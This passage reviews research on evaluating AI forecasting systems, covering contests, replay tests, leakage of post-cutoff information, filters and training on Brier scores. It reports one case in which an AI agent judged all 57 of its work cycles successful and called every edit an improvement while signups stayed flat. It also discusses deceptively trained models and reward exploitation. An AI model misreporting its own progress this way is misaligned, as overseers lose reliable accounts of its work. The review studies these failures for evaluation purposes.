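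Contest entries usually come from systems that combine a model with other models or tools. Cassi's system generates sub-questions and search queries, filters the results, collects forecasts from several models and has another model weigh their reasoning to produce a final forecast. The winning bot of the spring FutureEval tournament ran several news and research services in parallel and took screenshots of the web pages that would settle the questions. When such a system does well, its success is partly due to the search, the final calculation and the developer.

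Metaculus's own bots all use a prompt of about thirty lines and, in most cases, the same news service, so differences between them come mainly from the model. In spring 2026 Metaculus ran eight models at two levels of reasoning, and each scored better at the higher level. GPT-5.1's average peer score rose from 4.6 to 11.3. Eleven bots that combined DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements had scores too close to tell apart.

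The system built around a model has come to matter more. The best fixed-prompt bot came second of 96 entrants in the second quarter of 2025, but 18th of 173 in spring 2026. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) puts general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind specialised forecasting systems. A system's ranking can therefore mislead readers about how far to trust the model inside it.

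Combining bots' forecasts can improve their score. In spring, the best bot alone scored −4.51 against the Pros, while teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. But Wilson found that in summer a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, while a team of the top ten scored −0.26. The near-tie with the Pros is therefore a result for the median forecast of ten selected bots, not for any single model, and several of those bots already average over models from different companies.

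Prophet Arena gives every model the same news and market data, so differences in search don't affect the comparison. It also calculates what a bettor would have earned by following each model. In FutureX, agents do their own searching and give an answer, such as a name or a figure, without a probability, so the contest can't measure whether their confidence matches their accuracy.

None of these contests scores the reasoning behind a forecast. Suppose two bots each gave a 10% chance that OpenAI would file for a listing by 15 March. One reasoned that the company still had months of accounting work to do, and the other misread a headline about a different company. If no filing came, both would score 0.01. Metaculus's standard prompt includes the advice that good forecasters put extra weight on the status quo. This is sound advice when 67% of yes-or-no questions resolve as no, as they did in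 spring 2026, but a bot can improve its score by following it while understanding very little about the subject. Over hundreds of questions, poor reasoning should worsen a bot's score, but the poor arguments can't be identified from the final score alone.

De Neufville points out that a probability alone is of little use to decision makers, who need to know why something is likely and what would change it. Alexander notes that nobody has yet shown AI can make good conditional forecasts, such as how a Democratic win in the next election would affect the chance of a stock market crash. A model could match the Pros on both the election and the crash and still be wrong about how one affects the other.

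## Replaying past dates, and the leakage of later information

Live contests are slow, and nobody can rerun one under the same conditions, because the news and search results will have changed. Researchers therefore often use a *replay*, in which they ask a model to forecast, as if from a past date, events whose outcomes are now known. They can score the forecasts at once and repeat the test with another model or prompt. The main danger is *leakage*, in which information from after the forecast date reaches the model.

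### How a replay works

The testers pick a forecast date and a set of questions, cut off the model's sources at that date, ask for forecasts, and compare them with the known outcomes.

One way to cut off the sources is to build an archive of dated documents. *FutureSim* (2026) gives an agent news articles day by day, blocks web searches, and tests it on 330 questions that resolved between January and March 2026. The other way is to let the agent search today's web and filter out whatever is too recent. This is closer to how people use forecasting systems, but harder to do well. *Agentic Time Machine as an Infrastructure for Future-Event Forecasting* (Chai, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) builds such a filter.

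One of their questions asked for the highest price of Apple's shares on 23 January 2026, which was $249.41. Without the filter, an agent running GPT-5.4 gave that exact figure in all three runs. With the filter, it answered $250.90, $250.92 and $252.40. The exact answers were no evidence of forecasting skill, because the agent could look up the price.

### Outcomes in the training data

If a model's training data describe an event, the model can give the outcome without searching for it. *LEAF* (Tan, Parmar and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for forecasting with the help of news events, compared how well models predicted stock trends from before and after their training cutoffs. On average, models performed 147% better, in relative terms, on the periods before their cutoffs.

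Testers usually try to avoid leakage by asking only about events after the model's published cutoff, but these dates are approximate. Paleka and colleagues asked GPT-4o, whose official cutoff was October 2023, when President Biden met Xi Jinping that year. At first the model could not identify a meeting. When the system prompt gave its cutoff as November, it answered with the correct date, 15 November. This may have been a guess, because newspapers were already discussing a possible visit in October. Paleka and colleagues recommend asking only about events at least a few months after the stated cutoff, or after the model's release date.

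A common check for leakage is to compare a model's scores before and after its cutoff. Zhang and Stadie (2026) show in *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* that this check is unreliable. They scored five leading models on ForecastBench questions that all resolved at least 30 days after the models' cutoffs, so the models couldn't have memorised the answers. Four of the five still did significantly better on the earlier questions than on the later ones, by up to 0.061 in Brier score relative to the human crowd.

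The likely reason is that a model legitimately knows more about the world near its cutoff, and this knowledge goes out of date. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2025) found the same pattern with Daily Oracle, a benchmark that automatically turns each day's news into questions. Models' accuracy fell as their training data aged, even when they could retrieve news articles. So an old model may do badly in a replay of recent events because its knowledge is stale, even if its judgment is as good as a newer model's.

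Zhang and Stadie prove that forecasts and outcomes alone can't separate memorised answers from this legitimate knowledge, however many questions there are, so they also use outside information. General knowledge should fade gradually around the training cutoff, while memorised outcomes should stop there, so a jump in error at that date suggests leakage. They can also compare the model with another whose training data contain none of the answers.

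The paper tests these methods on two copies of a model trained on the same articles, except that one copy's articles stated the outcomes of forecasting questions. One such article per question improved that copy's Brier score by about 0.01, and 64 improved it by 0.063. The methods detected the planted leakage at the right date and found none in the other copy.

Even a partial memory can distort a score badly. Suppose a model's honest forecast would have a Brier score of *b*, and leaked information moves the forecast a fraction *w* of the way toward the outcome. The new score is

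(1 − w)² × b

Suppose a model with no memory of the outcome would forecast an event at 40%, and the event happens. The squared error *b* is then 0.36. If a vague memory of the outcome moves the forecast halfway to certainty, to 70%, *b* falls to 0.09. A forecast of 100% would bring *b* to 0, so the vague memory gives three quarters of the possible improvement.

Zhang and Stadie found one sign of leakage among current models, a jump of 0.078 at GPT-5.5's December 2025 cutoff, measured against forecasts that related models had made live. Only 60 of the questions fell before the cutoff, and a comparison with other companies' models gave a smaller jump that was not significant. They found no significant leakage in five models that the simple check would have flagged as suspicious, though these tests could easily have missed an effect smaller than 0.05.

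### Pages that change after their date

Search engines let users exclude pages dated after a given day, and many replays have relied on this filter. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, measured how well it works. They took 393 resolved questions from Metaculus tournaments, set the date limit to the day each question opened, and collected about 100 pages per question from Google. They did the same with DuckDuckGo for 389 of the questions. A language model then rated how much each page revealed about the question's outcome.

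| Share of questions with at least one page that… | Google | DuckDuckGo |
|---|---|---|
| contained major later information | 71% | 81% |
| directly revealed the answer | 41% | 55% |

About a third of the pages contained information from after the date limit. On Google, the share was 46% for questions from 2021 and 27% for those from 2025, probably because older pages have had more time to change. The language model's ratings matched human ratings exactly on 76% of a sample of 134 pages, and most disagreements were between neighbouring grades.

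El Lahib and colleagues describe four ways in which later information gets through:

- **Updated pages.** For a question from 2021 about North Korean missile tests, Google returned a database that first appeared in 2017 but listed launches up to 2023.
- **Surrounding material.** An article from 2016 was itself harmless, but a list of related stories beside it mentioned a launch in December 2023.
- **Wrong dates.** A page that gave 2020 as the date of its last update mentioned Finland joining NATO in 2023.
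- **Missing events.** A timeline of conflict between the US and Iran ran to 2025 without mentioning a war, which suggested the answer to a question about whether there would be one by 2024.

The order of search results can also leak later information. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "wuhan" with a date limit of December 2018, the results prominently featured the city's Institute of Virology, which became famous only during the pandemic. Even if every page is authentic, the ranking reflects which ones later turned out to matter. Historical data can change as well. Enron revised its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002, and many databases no longer show the original numbers.

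El Lahib and colleagues tested how much leaked information helps a model by giving it different sets of pages for 93 yes-or-no questions. Its Brier score improved from 0.242 with clean pages to 0.108 with the pages that leaked most. This is probably close to a worst case, because every question had at least one page that revealed the answer, and the model read only the leaking pages, about five per question, instead of having to find them among a hundred others.

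### System prompts and the choice of questions

Companies often add a hidden system prompt to their chatbots. According to Paleka and colleagues, the prompt for Anthropic's Claude.ai reportedly stated that Donald Trump had taken office on 20 January 2025, although the model's training data ended in November 2024. A replayed question about who would be president in February 2025 would then have tested only whether the model could read its prompt. Testers can usually avoid this by connecting to the model directly and writing their own system prompt.

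Leakage through the choice of questions is harder to avoid. Suppose someone asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth II would live to be 100. She would have turned 100 in 2026, so if the question had resolved by 2025, the answer had to be no. If a model is told that it is taking part in a replay in 2025, it can work out the answer without any information about her health. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one published set had resolved early in this way, and at least 10% of those in another were trivial for a similar reason.

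Questions based on news reports have a related problem, because the news mostly covers things that happened. *Are LLMs Prescient?* instructs Daily Oracle's question writer to start from a new event in each article. One resulting question, which nobody would have asked beforehand, was whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block of a Detroit street in early November 2024. The benchmark also includes altered questions with the opposite answer, but Paleka and colleagues found that even weak classifiers could answer over 80% of its yes-or-no questions correctly. This makes its absolute accuracy figures hard to interpret. The finding that accuracy falls as training data ages is less vulnerable, since a shortcut that works equally well every month wouldn't cause a decline.

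A good remedy is to include a question only if testers could by now have confirmed *every* possible answer. Another is to choose events by a mechanical rule. *Global Merger-Arbitrage Forecasting with Language Models* (Jajal, Mucha and colleagues, 2026) started from announced takeovers of public companies and selected deals by fixed criteria, such as a minimum size, rather than newsworthiness. It also excluded news feeds and the open web, relying instead on dated company filings and commercial databases. Restricting the sources works well for mergers, where filings contain much of the important information, but it would remove most of the evidence for a question about a war or an election.

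### Filters and what they cost

Tan and colleagues used two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, to check the news events that LEAF supplies to forecasters. LEAF keeps an event only if both models agree that it is real and on when it became public. In an audit of 500 events by 47 specialists in fields such as finance and meteorology, the check reduced the number of events containing later information from 43 (8.6%) to eight (1.6%), five of which were off by only one day. The share of correct dates rose from 61% to 81%. The check also discarded many events, ranging from 24% for weather to 73% for commodities.

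Chai and colleagues' filter works on the live web. Whenever the agent runs a search or opens a page, another language model reads the result before the agent does and removes anything that reveals the answer or shows a date after the cutoff. On 61 past questions, the filter lowered the scores of five models by 25 to 37 points out of 100. That drop measures the advantage of unrestricted access to today's web, so it overstates the leakage in a replay that already has a date limit.

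Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, combines four layers of defence:

1. The search engine excludes pages dated after the forecast date.
2. A language model reads the remaining results and drops those that contain later information.
3. Tools for data such as share prices return nothing from after the forecast date.
4. The system blocks web addresses that could show how the question resolved.

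The second layer is necessary because a page can keep its old date after its text changes. The first layer saves a lot of money, since without it the system would fetch and read many more pages only to discard them. Testing one forecasting method on 400 questions, with five attempts at each, cost about $250.

Both projects checked their filters' decisions. Chai and colleagues compared them with labels assigned without knowledge of those decisions, while Murphy used another language model to judge them.

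| Filter | Leaks missed | Clean items removed |
|---|---|---|
| Chai and colleagues, search results | 2 of 26 | 4 of 124 |
| Chai and colleagues, full pages | 0 of 41 | 14 of 109 |
| Murphy, search results | 21 of 341 | 577 of 1,931 |

Murphy's filter let through few leaks but removed 30% of the clean results. Only 1.5% of the results the agent saw were leaks, but it read many results for each question, so 14 of the 76 questions on which it searched the web (18%) had at least one leak. The rate per question seems more useful to report, because a single page can reveal the answer. The same caution applies to LEAF's 1.6%, which is a rate per event.

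Chai and colleagues argue that removing too much is the safer mistake, because an agent that loses a clean page can look for a similar one, but an agent that finds the answer stops forecasting. This is mostly convincing, but their filter also has access to the correct answer, which creates another problem. One question asked whether *Bugonia* would get an Oscar nomination for Best Picture. The filter blocked a *Variety* article published before the announcement because the article predicted the nomination. If the film had not been nominated, the same article would not have revealed the answer, and the filter might well have kept it. Such a filter tends to remove correct predictions and leave wrong ones, which makes forecasting harder than it was at the time.

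Filters can also make forecasting too easy. Paleka and colleagues point out that an article may have contained misleading evidence before someone updated it with the outcome. A forecaster at the time would have had to deal with that evidence, but the filter removes the whole article. Fixing this requires an archive made before the outcome.

### WorldReasoner and the grading of reasons

Most replays score only the answer. *WorldReasoner* (Chi, Chamoun and colleagues, 2026) also scores the sources an agent cites and the causes it names. The benchmark has 345 resolved questions, 248 from news articles and 97 from Polymarket. For each question, the agent can use only articles dated before the forecast date. It gives a probability and its sources, and in some settings it also draws a graph of the events it expects to lead to the outcome.

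Chi and colleagues build the reference for grading after the question has resolved. One AI agent, which knows the outcome, collects articles and writes an explanation of what caused it. Another turns the explanation into a graph of dated events and rates how strongly each event pushed toward or against the outcome. The five events with the highest ratings become the *key events*. The benchmark then calculates three scores:

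- **Outcome:** how often the answer was right, along with the Brier and logarithmic scores.
- **Evidence:** the share of the agent's sources that also appear in the reference.
- **Reasoning:** the share of key events that appear in the agent's graph, with similar wording and a date within seven days.

Six models attempted up to 120 of the questions in six settings. The forecast date was halfway through each question's period unless the table lists a different date.

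| Setting | Right answers | Sources in the reference | Key events found |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 58.7% | – | – |
| No search, with a causal graph | 56.6% | – | 4.9% |
| Search | 68.8% | 62.9% | – |
| Search and graph | 64.4% | 58.5% | 9.8% |
| Search and graph, one day before resolution | 74.7% | 68.4% | 14.4% |
| Live web, no date limit | 88.8% | – | 10.5% |

Search helped most. Drawing a causal graph didn't improve accuracy and may have reduced it slightly, so making a model state its causal reasoning does not reliably improve its forecasts. When agents used both search and a graph, 62.6% of their sources were in the reference when their answer was right and 48.0% when it was wrong. Chi and colleagues interpret this as evidence that good grounding is associated with correct forecasts.

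Hindsight alone could produce some of that gap. The reference contains articles that help explain what happened, so an agent that expected the actual outcome probably cited similar ones. An agent that expected the opposite probably cited articles that supported its view, which are less likely to be in the reference even if they were the best evidence available at the time.

The reasoning score has a more serious problem. Suppose an agent warns in October that a strike or a court ruling could delay a product launch. Neither happens, but a factory fire delays the launch. The fire counts as a key event, and the agent gets no credit for its two sensible warnings. To get credit for the fire, it would have had to predict it to within a week. Even agents with access to the live web, which could often look up what had happened, found only 10.5% of the key events. The low scores therefore seem to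 reflect the references and the strict matching more than the agents' foresight.

Chi and colleagues checked the references. Reviewers accepted 336 of 492 events (68%), rejected 113 for factual errors such as a wrong date or a source that didn't support the event, and left 43 unresolved. But the reviewers had to read the explanation of the outcome first, which could make almost any event look relevant, and they didn't check every causal link or rating. In another check, the overall direction of the graph matched the movement of the Polymarket price for 75% of 81 questions. This is weak support, because market prices normally move toward the outcome and the graph's author already knew the outcome.

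The outcome score doesn't depend on these references, so it doesn't have this problem. A fairer test of the reasoning would be to give the agent's graph to a second forecaster who has the same dated articles but doesn't know the outcome, and measure how much the graph improves the forecast.

Without search, GPT-5.4 answered 69.2% of Chi and colleagues' 120 questions correctly, but only 52.7% of the 55 that opened after its cutoff in August 2025. Chi and colleagues attribute the difference to memorised facts, but GPT-5.4 can't have memorised most of the outcomes, because most of the questions resolved between December 2025 and February 2026. The other 65 questions may have been easier, or the training data may have contained useful early clues, an ambiguity that Zhang and Stadie warn about.

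### Comparing replays with live tests

Replays are best for comparing versions of a system under identical conditions. For example, *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) tested agents built on eight models and found that access to dated sources improved every agent's Brier score. Testers can also ask the same question as of several past dates. In WorldReasoner, the accuracy of three models that used search and a graph rose from about 62–65% early in a question's period to 77–80% on the day before it resolved. A live test could do this too, but only by collecting forecasts throughout the period, and testers couldn't go back to try a different prompt.

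Leakage can still affect such comparisons, because a better search agent may also be better at finding leaked answers. Showing that a model can forecast as well as people requires live questions, whose outcomes can't have been memorised or found on updated pages. Paleka and colleagues recommend live tests for final claims about a system.

Chai and colleagues compared replay scores from 11 runs with live scores from one week of the FutureX contest in May 2026 and found a correlation of 0.92. The 11 runs came from five methods, and runs of the same method shared one live score, so the comparison has at most five independent points. With five points, a correlation of 0.92 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.2 to nearly 1. Four of the five methods also used the same model, GPT-5.4. The result shows that this replay put a few systems in roughly the right order, but not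 that a given replay score means the same level of skill on live questions.

*FinForesight* (2026), a financial forecasting benchmark, directly compares replays with live forecasts. According to the paper, it is still unclear whether controlled replays reliably reflect live performance across financial tasks. Larger studies of this kind would be valuable, and they needn't be expensive if developers save every live forecast their systems make. Zhang and Stadie have already used ForecastBench's archive of live forecasts as the clean comparison in their test of GPT-5.5.

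## Agreement with other measures, and the effect of training on outcomes

Testing forecasts against events takes a lot of time and effort. If models that do well on ordinary benchmarks always forecast well too, developers could use those benchmarks instead of waiting for the events.

### Forecasting and general ability

Early evidence suggested that the models people preferred also tended to forecast better. In 2024, Karger and colleagues found a correlation of −0.68 between models' Brier scores on ForecastBench (lower is better) and their ratings on LMArena, then called Chatbot Arena.

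*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures. It compares models' ranks in three forecasting tests with their ranks on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many public benchmarks into one number.

| Forecasting test | Models | Rank correlation with the index | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| FutureEval | 18 | 0.89 | 0.67 to 0.97 |
| Prophet Arena | 9 | 0.74 | 0.11 to 1.00 |
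| ForecastBench | 17 | 0.62 | 0.18 to 0.88 |

ForecastBench's correlation is lower than the others partly because it had no scores for six of the eight most capable models in the study, and correlations tend to shrink when one end of the range is missing. On the 14 models that both ForecastBench and FutureEval cover, the correlations are 0.73 and 0.80, too close to tell apart.

Forecasting leaderboards rank models much as general benchmarks do, at least when the models differ widely in ability. But a ranking can't show how good the forecasts are, or which errors all the models share. Lee and colleagues examined both using simulations of a city, a strategy game and an epidemic. They saved each simulation partway through and continued it 1,000 times with different random numbers. They took the share of continuations in which an event occurred as its true probability, q, and scored a forecast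 p by (p − q)², so luck had almost no effect on the score.

Across 24 models, the combined score correlated at 0.86 with the index, but even the strongest models made large errors. In the city, rare events had an average probability of 1.5%, while the models' average forecasts for them ranged from 5% to 30%. On questions of moderate probability in the strategy game, no model beat a base rate calculated from other games, though this was a demanding comparison because the models had not seen those games. When the researchers revealed a relevant fact about the game's future, models usually moved their forecasts in the right direction but by the wrong amount, and the forecasts did not improve on average. This result supports Alexander's doubts about whether AI can make good conditional forecasts.

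TruthSeekingGym's developers tested whether a system prompt that improves forecasting also improves other judgments. They measured the accuracy of about ten models in forecasting and academic review under various prompts. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports zero correlation between forecasting accuracy and review accuracy across prompts.

This is compatible with the high correlations across models. The average Brier score varied by only about 0.02 across prompts, from 0.215 to 0.235, compared with 0.07 across models. With so little variation, noise can easily hide a modest relationship. Still, a prompt tuned on forecasting questions may not help with reviewing papers.

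### Explaining an advance and predicting it

*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a sharper split between forecasting and another skill. Its test, CUSP, contains 17,429 questions about 4,760 scientific advances from January 2024 to March 2026. Depending on the question, a model must say whether an advance will happen by a given date, choose which of four approaches will achieve it, propose its own approach, or predict when the advance will become public.

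GPT-5.4 was the best of the six models at choosing the approach. The table compares its results on advances from before and after its training cutoff of August 2025.

| Task | Before the cutoff | After the cutoff | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the advance happen? | 50.3% | 49.1% | 50% |
| Which of four approaches will work? | 83.0% | 79.2% | 25% |
| Propose an approach (score out of 10) | 5.04 | 5.04 | – |

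All six models scored between about 45% and 53% on the yes-or-no questions about advances after their cutoffs. Wu and colleagues conclude that models can reason about science much better than they can forecast it.

The first column shows that GPT-5.4 did no better on advances that its training data could have covered, so lack of foresight can't be the whole reason for its chance-level score. The questions may be part of the reason. One was whether a method would show by December 2025 that a certain kind of drug strengthens the pain relief from morphine and fentanyl in mice without adding to their effects on breathing and the heart. GPT-5.4 answered no, on the grounds that such a specific finding was unlikely to appear by that date. This reasoning was sensible, but the answer was yes, because the question came from a paper that reported the finding.

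Wu and colleagues create questions with the answer "no" by altering the published claim. In the altered version of this question, the drugs do not strengthen or prolong the pain relief. GPT-5.4 answered yes, which counted as wrong. But one paper's finding doesn't rule out that another laboratory has shown something different.

The predicted dates have a related problem, because CUSP includes only advances that had happened by March 2026. GPT-5.4's dates were 9.5 months too late on average, and every other model's were late too. For GPT-5.4, the correct dates after its cutoff all fell within about seven months, so a forecaster who thought an advance might take several years was bound to look late. Always giving the average correct date would have scored 0.857, against GPT-5.4's 0.270, but nobody could have known that date in advance.

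A comparison with people suggests that the questions can be answered. Given the same evidence about 100 advances in AI, people answered 73.0% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, compared with 52.5% for GPT-4o. The comparison is limited because people took part after many of the advances had happened and may have half remembered some they didn't consciously recognise, and because GPT-4o is long out of date.

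The safest conclusion is narrower than the paper's title. Choosing among four approaches is easier when the question includes the fact that one of them will succeed. A laboratory deciding what to fund doesn't have that information, so a model's good record at explaining advances is a poor reason to trust its estimate of whether a project will work.

### Whether changes of mind are predictable

Many questions never resolve, so researchers have looked for signs of good judgment that need no outcome. One is that a rational person can't predict the direction in which they will change their mind. Someone who expects to be 80% sure tomorrow should be 80% sure today. In symbols,

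E[later belief | present belief] = present belief

Mathematicians call this the *martingale property*. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, test it by fitting a line to a model's beliefs at the beginning and end of a stretch of reasoning:

change in belief = M × starting belief + constant + noise

The slope M is the Martingale Score. It should be about zero, and a positive value means that the model's updates tend to reinforce its initial beliefs. With M = 0.04, for example, a belief that starts at 80% will on average move 2.4 percentage points further upward than one that starts at 20%.

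He and colleagues tested six models, all now old, with several prompts. They used GPT-4o to assign a probability to the belief expressed at each step of the reasoning. When the models reasoned step by step, M was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting questions, 0.086 on whether a conference would accept a paper, and 0.103 on opinions from a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their minds.

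On forecasting questions, combinations with an M further from zero also had worse Brier scores. He and colleagues list the lack of a demonstrated correlation with accuracy in academic review among their paper's limitations, and suspect that acceptance decisions are too noisy, although *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* says the measure predicts accuracy there too. The evidence for the measure therefore comes from forecasting, where outcomes are available anyway, and its usefulness for moral or philosophical questions is an extrapolation.

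A model that assigns probabilities at random and never revises them gets a perfect Martingale Score, because every change is zero and so M is zero. Comparing its probabilities with actual events would show that they have no predictive value.

The score can also penalise reasoning that helps. Suppose a model starts at 60% on events that happen 80% of the time, and at 40% on events that happen 20% of the time. Reasoning then moves it to 80% and 20%. Its Brier score improves from 0.20 to 0.16, but M is 2, a very large value, because the starting beliefs perfectly predict the changes. The high M reflects a real flaw, since the starting beliefs were too cautious, but the reasoning corrected it. Someone who read M as a measure of confirmation bias would wrongly conclude that the reasoning was at fault.

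### Consistency between answers and between models

*Mutual predictability*, which tracked LMArena ratings well in TruthSeekingGym, comes from a 2025 paper by Wen and colleagues. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) defines it by adding up the log probabilities that a judge model gives to each answer after seeing the others:

Σ log₂ P(answer n | the other answers, question n)

The total is −15 bits if the judge gives each of 100 answers a probability of 90%, and −74 bits if it gives each a probability of 60%. The measure is based on the idea that true beliefs tend to support one another, so a consistent set of answers is more likely to be correct.

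TruthSeekingGym's developers extended the measure from yes-or-no answers to free text, and found that its correlation with LMArena depended on the kind of judge. Base models, which have had no training after the initial stage, worked best. They worked better as they got larger, while judges trained to follow instructions got worse. The developers suggest that the extra capacity of the larger instruction-trained judges is used for things like response style.

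The weakness is that a model's answers can be consistent and still be false. If LatGPT, a hypothetical chatbot of 1543, answered every question about the heavens from Ptolemy's astronomy, its answers would fit together very well, especially to a judge trained on the same books. A model that answered yes to everything would also be easy to predict. Agreement with LMArena doesn't rule out such failures, because people can also prefer false answers.

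*Peer prediction* compares answers from different models. The idea comes from economics, where it is used to reward honest reports that nobody can check. A participant gets a larger reward if its answer helps predict what others will answer. This is uplift measured on another participant's answer instead of on an event. Honest, informative answers tend to help because, unlike invented or empty ones, they reflect the same facts as other people's honest answers.

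*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applied peer prediction to language models with up to 405 billion parameters. Malicious training had made an 8-billion-parameter model less truthful. Retraining it with a reward based on peer prediction restored most of the lost truthfulness, even when a model with only 0.135 billion parameters calculated the reward. An ordinary AI judge did worse than guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction resisted deception better as the gap in ability widened, including at gaps of more than 100 times.

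This would be very useful for supervising models more capable than their judges. But peer prediction can't reliably detect an error that the participants share. If every chatbot in 1543 had learned from church texts, their answers about the Earth would have predicted one another well, but Galileo would still have seen the same phases of Venus in 1610. Models that learn from the same web pages, or from one another's output, are more likely to share errors.

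### An agent that approved all its own work

A judge can also go wrong because it sees only a description of the results. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) describes an AI agent that spent six weeks trying to grow a consumer web service. The agent worked in cycles and judged at the end of each one whether it had made progress. It accepted all 57 cycles it evaluated, while signups, payments and web traffic stayed at zero or flat.

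The agent was partly following its instructions, which defined a cycle as successful if it produced a new way of analysing the problem. Park and Choi treat this single case only as motivation for a controlled experiment. In the experiment, an agent edited a signup page, and a simulator it couldn't access calculated how many visitors would sign up. The conditions differed only in how each edit was approved. Each condition had three runs of six edits, starting from an average of 33.3 signups.

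| What decided whether to keep an edit | Kept edits that failed to raise signups | Average final signups |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own report | 56% | 76.7 |
| A stronger model that read the page and the edit | 44% | 86.7 |
| The simulator's signup count | 0% (by design) | 113.0 |

The agent described all 54 of its edits as improvements. The stronger model judged the edits more critically, but it also rejected 37.5% of those that helped. On a second task, success meant meeting five requirements that anyone could check on the page, such as having an email field, and the same judge kept no useless edits. It evidently failed on the first task because nothing on the page showed how visitors would react.

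The size of the gap depends on rules that Park and Choi wrote into the simulator, under which testimonials and other plausible additions often reduce signups. But the explanation also applies outside the simulator. A careful reader can judge whether an argument is coherent without being able to predict how customers will respond or what an experiment will show.

### Training on the Brier score

If a test against events measures something valuable, an obvious next step is to train on it. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts, and training makes the higher-reward attempts more likely. For forecasting, the reward can be minus the Brier score.

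When TruthSeekingGym's developers tried this, the model improved significantly on questions like those it had trained on. The improvement was larger than from supervised fine-tuning (training it to imitate example answers) or from including a few examples in its prompt. Both calibration and discrimination improved. Supervised fine-tuning made calibration worse, but improved discrimination by more than enough to compensate.

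When the developers trained models on one sign of truth-seeking and tested them on another, the training didn't help or did harm about half the time. Training on forecasting accuracy did make answers more consistent with one another, and training on the Brier score also reduced the models' tendency to give whatever answer people would find acceptable.

The same post contains a sentence that seems to conflict with these gains: "No training setup manages to improve ground-truth accuracy on forecasting questions." The sentence appears in the discussion of transfer, while the gains from training with the Brier score were on questions similar to the training ones. It therefore probably means that training on something else never improved forecasting accuracy. The post doesn't state this, and the transfer results include a model trained on forecasting accuracy itself, so this reading may not fully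 resolve the conflict.

The developers got better transfer from a different reward. They listed the considerations that people had raised about a question and rewarded the model for the share it mentioned, without penalising it for adding others. This produced very large improvements on other subjects and measures, which the developers attributed to the model's ability to use much longer reasoning. Training a model this way first and on the Brier score afterward worked poorly, even though a model that thinks of more considerations might be expected to learn more from forecasting practice.

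### Learning from tomorrow's news

*FutureWorld* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trains an agent on live events. At eight each evening, the system gives the agent about 500 yes-or-no questions that should resolve the next day, such as whether the highest temperature in Dallas will be 84–85°F. The agent has to search the web at least once before giving a probability. The following evening, the system looks up the outcomes, gives each forecast a reward equal to minus its squared error, and updates the model.

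Han and colleagues trained three small models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, for eight days, then tested the version saved after each day on the same 500 new questions. Accuracy, Brier scores and calibration generally improved from day to day. On a separate test that included numerical and multiple-choice questions, some of the trained agents beat GPT-5.4 with web search, but that test ran for only five days, with at most 50 questions a day.

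It is less clear what the models learned. On average, the system discarded 35.65% of questions because they had no outcome available by the deadline. At that rate, eight days would supply only about 2,600 usable questions. A model could improve quickly just by learning that narrow questions, like the one about Dallas, usually resolve as no. One could measure how much of the gain came from such patterns by comparing the trained models with an untrained one after adjusting its probabilities with a simple formula.

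Other projects train on past events. Han and colleagues describe one from 2025, in which Turtel and others trained a 14-billion-parameter model on more than 110,000 resolved Polymarket questions and made it substantially more accurate. Another, from 2026, involved Mantic, the start-up that later won the Metaculus Cup. It trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions and improved results on a Metaculus benchmark. Both projects gathered the background information before training, so the models didn't learn how to search. Past questions let developers train on far more events, but a model would learn to look for leaks if the background material revealed any outcomes.

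Details of the training method can undo the incentive for accurate probabilities that a proper scoring rule gives. FutureWorld uses GRPO, a common algorithm that samples several answers to a question and compares their rewards. In its original form, GRPO also divides the differences in reward by their spread, so that every question has a similar influence. Suppose an event has a true chance of 70% and the model samples forecasts of 75% and 85%. The 75% forecast is better because its expected Brier score is lower (0.213 against 0.233). But after the division, the forecast closer to the outcome gets +1 and the other gets −1, whatever the size of their errors. The 85% forecast is closer whenever the event happens, which is 70% of the time, so training pushes the model toward 85% and eventually toward certainty.

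Without the division, the heavy loss the other 30% of the time would correct this. FutureWorld samples four forecasts per question, and the same problem arises when the forecasts are close together. Calibration still improved during FutureWorld's eight days of training, so the effect may be small over a short run.

### Rewards from the probability of text

Training on events requires somebody to write and resolve questions. A likelihood-based reward avoids this by using existing text. VR-CLI, which Gurung and Lapata introduced in 2025 for story writing, has a model reason about what should come next and rewards it according to how much that reasoning raises the probability of the real next chapter. Its reward is likelihood lift, the measure that Ranard applied to equations.

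Any book or paper can provide such rewards. The score can reasonably favour whatever the author wrote in fiction, where there is no other truth to predict. But training on scientific papers could teach a model to exploit the weaknesses of Ranard's score, for instance by copying nearby text to prime the second forecaster instead of predicting the result.

### Does learning to predict help a model act?

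Some developers train agents to predict the consequences of their actions, hoping the agents will then choose better actions. *Does Learning to Predict the World Help Agents Act?* (Che, Yan and colleagues, September 2026) tested whether this works, using an unusually good control.

The experiments used text-based environments in which an agent carries out tasks such as heating an apple and putting it in a bin. During training, the agent predicted what it would observe after each action, and it received more reward the closer its prediction was to the real observation. A second version trained on observations from unrelated moments, so it learned false consequences. A third received rewards decided by coin toss. The table shows the results for household tasks when the agent could see a list of permitted actions.

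| Training | Correct predictions | Success on one attempt | Tasks solved at least once in 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8% | 11.5% | 56.2% |
| True observations | 57.0% | 37.3% | 83.9% |
| Mismatched observations | 27.3% | 34.6% | 83.2% |
| Random rewards | 52.8% | 30.4% | 87.2% |

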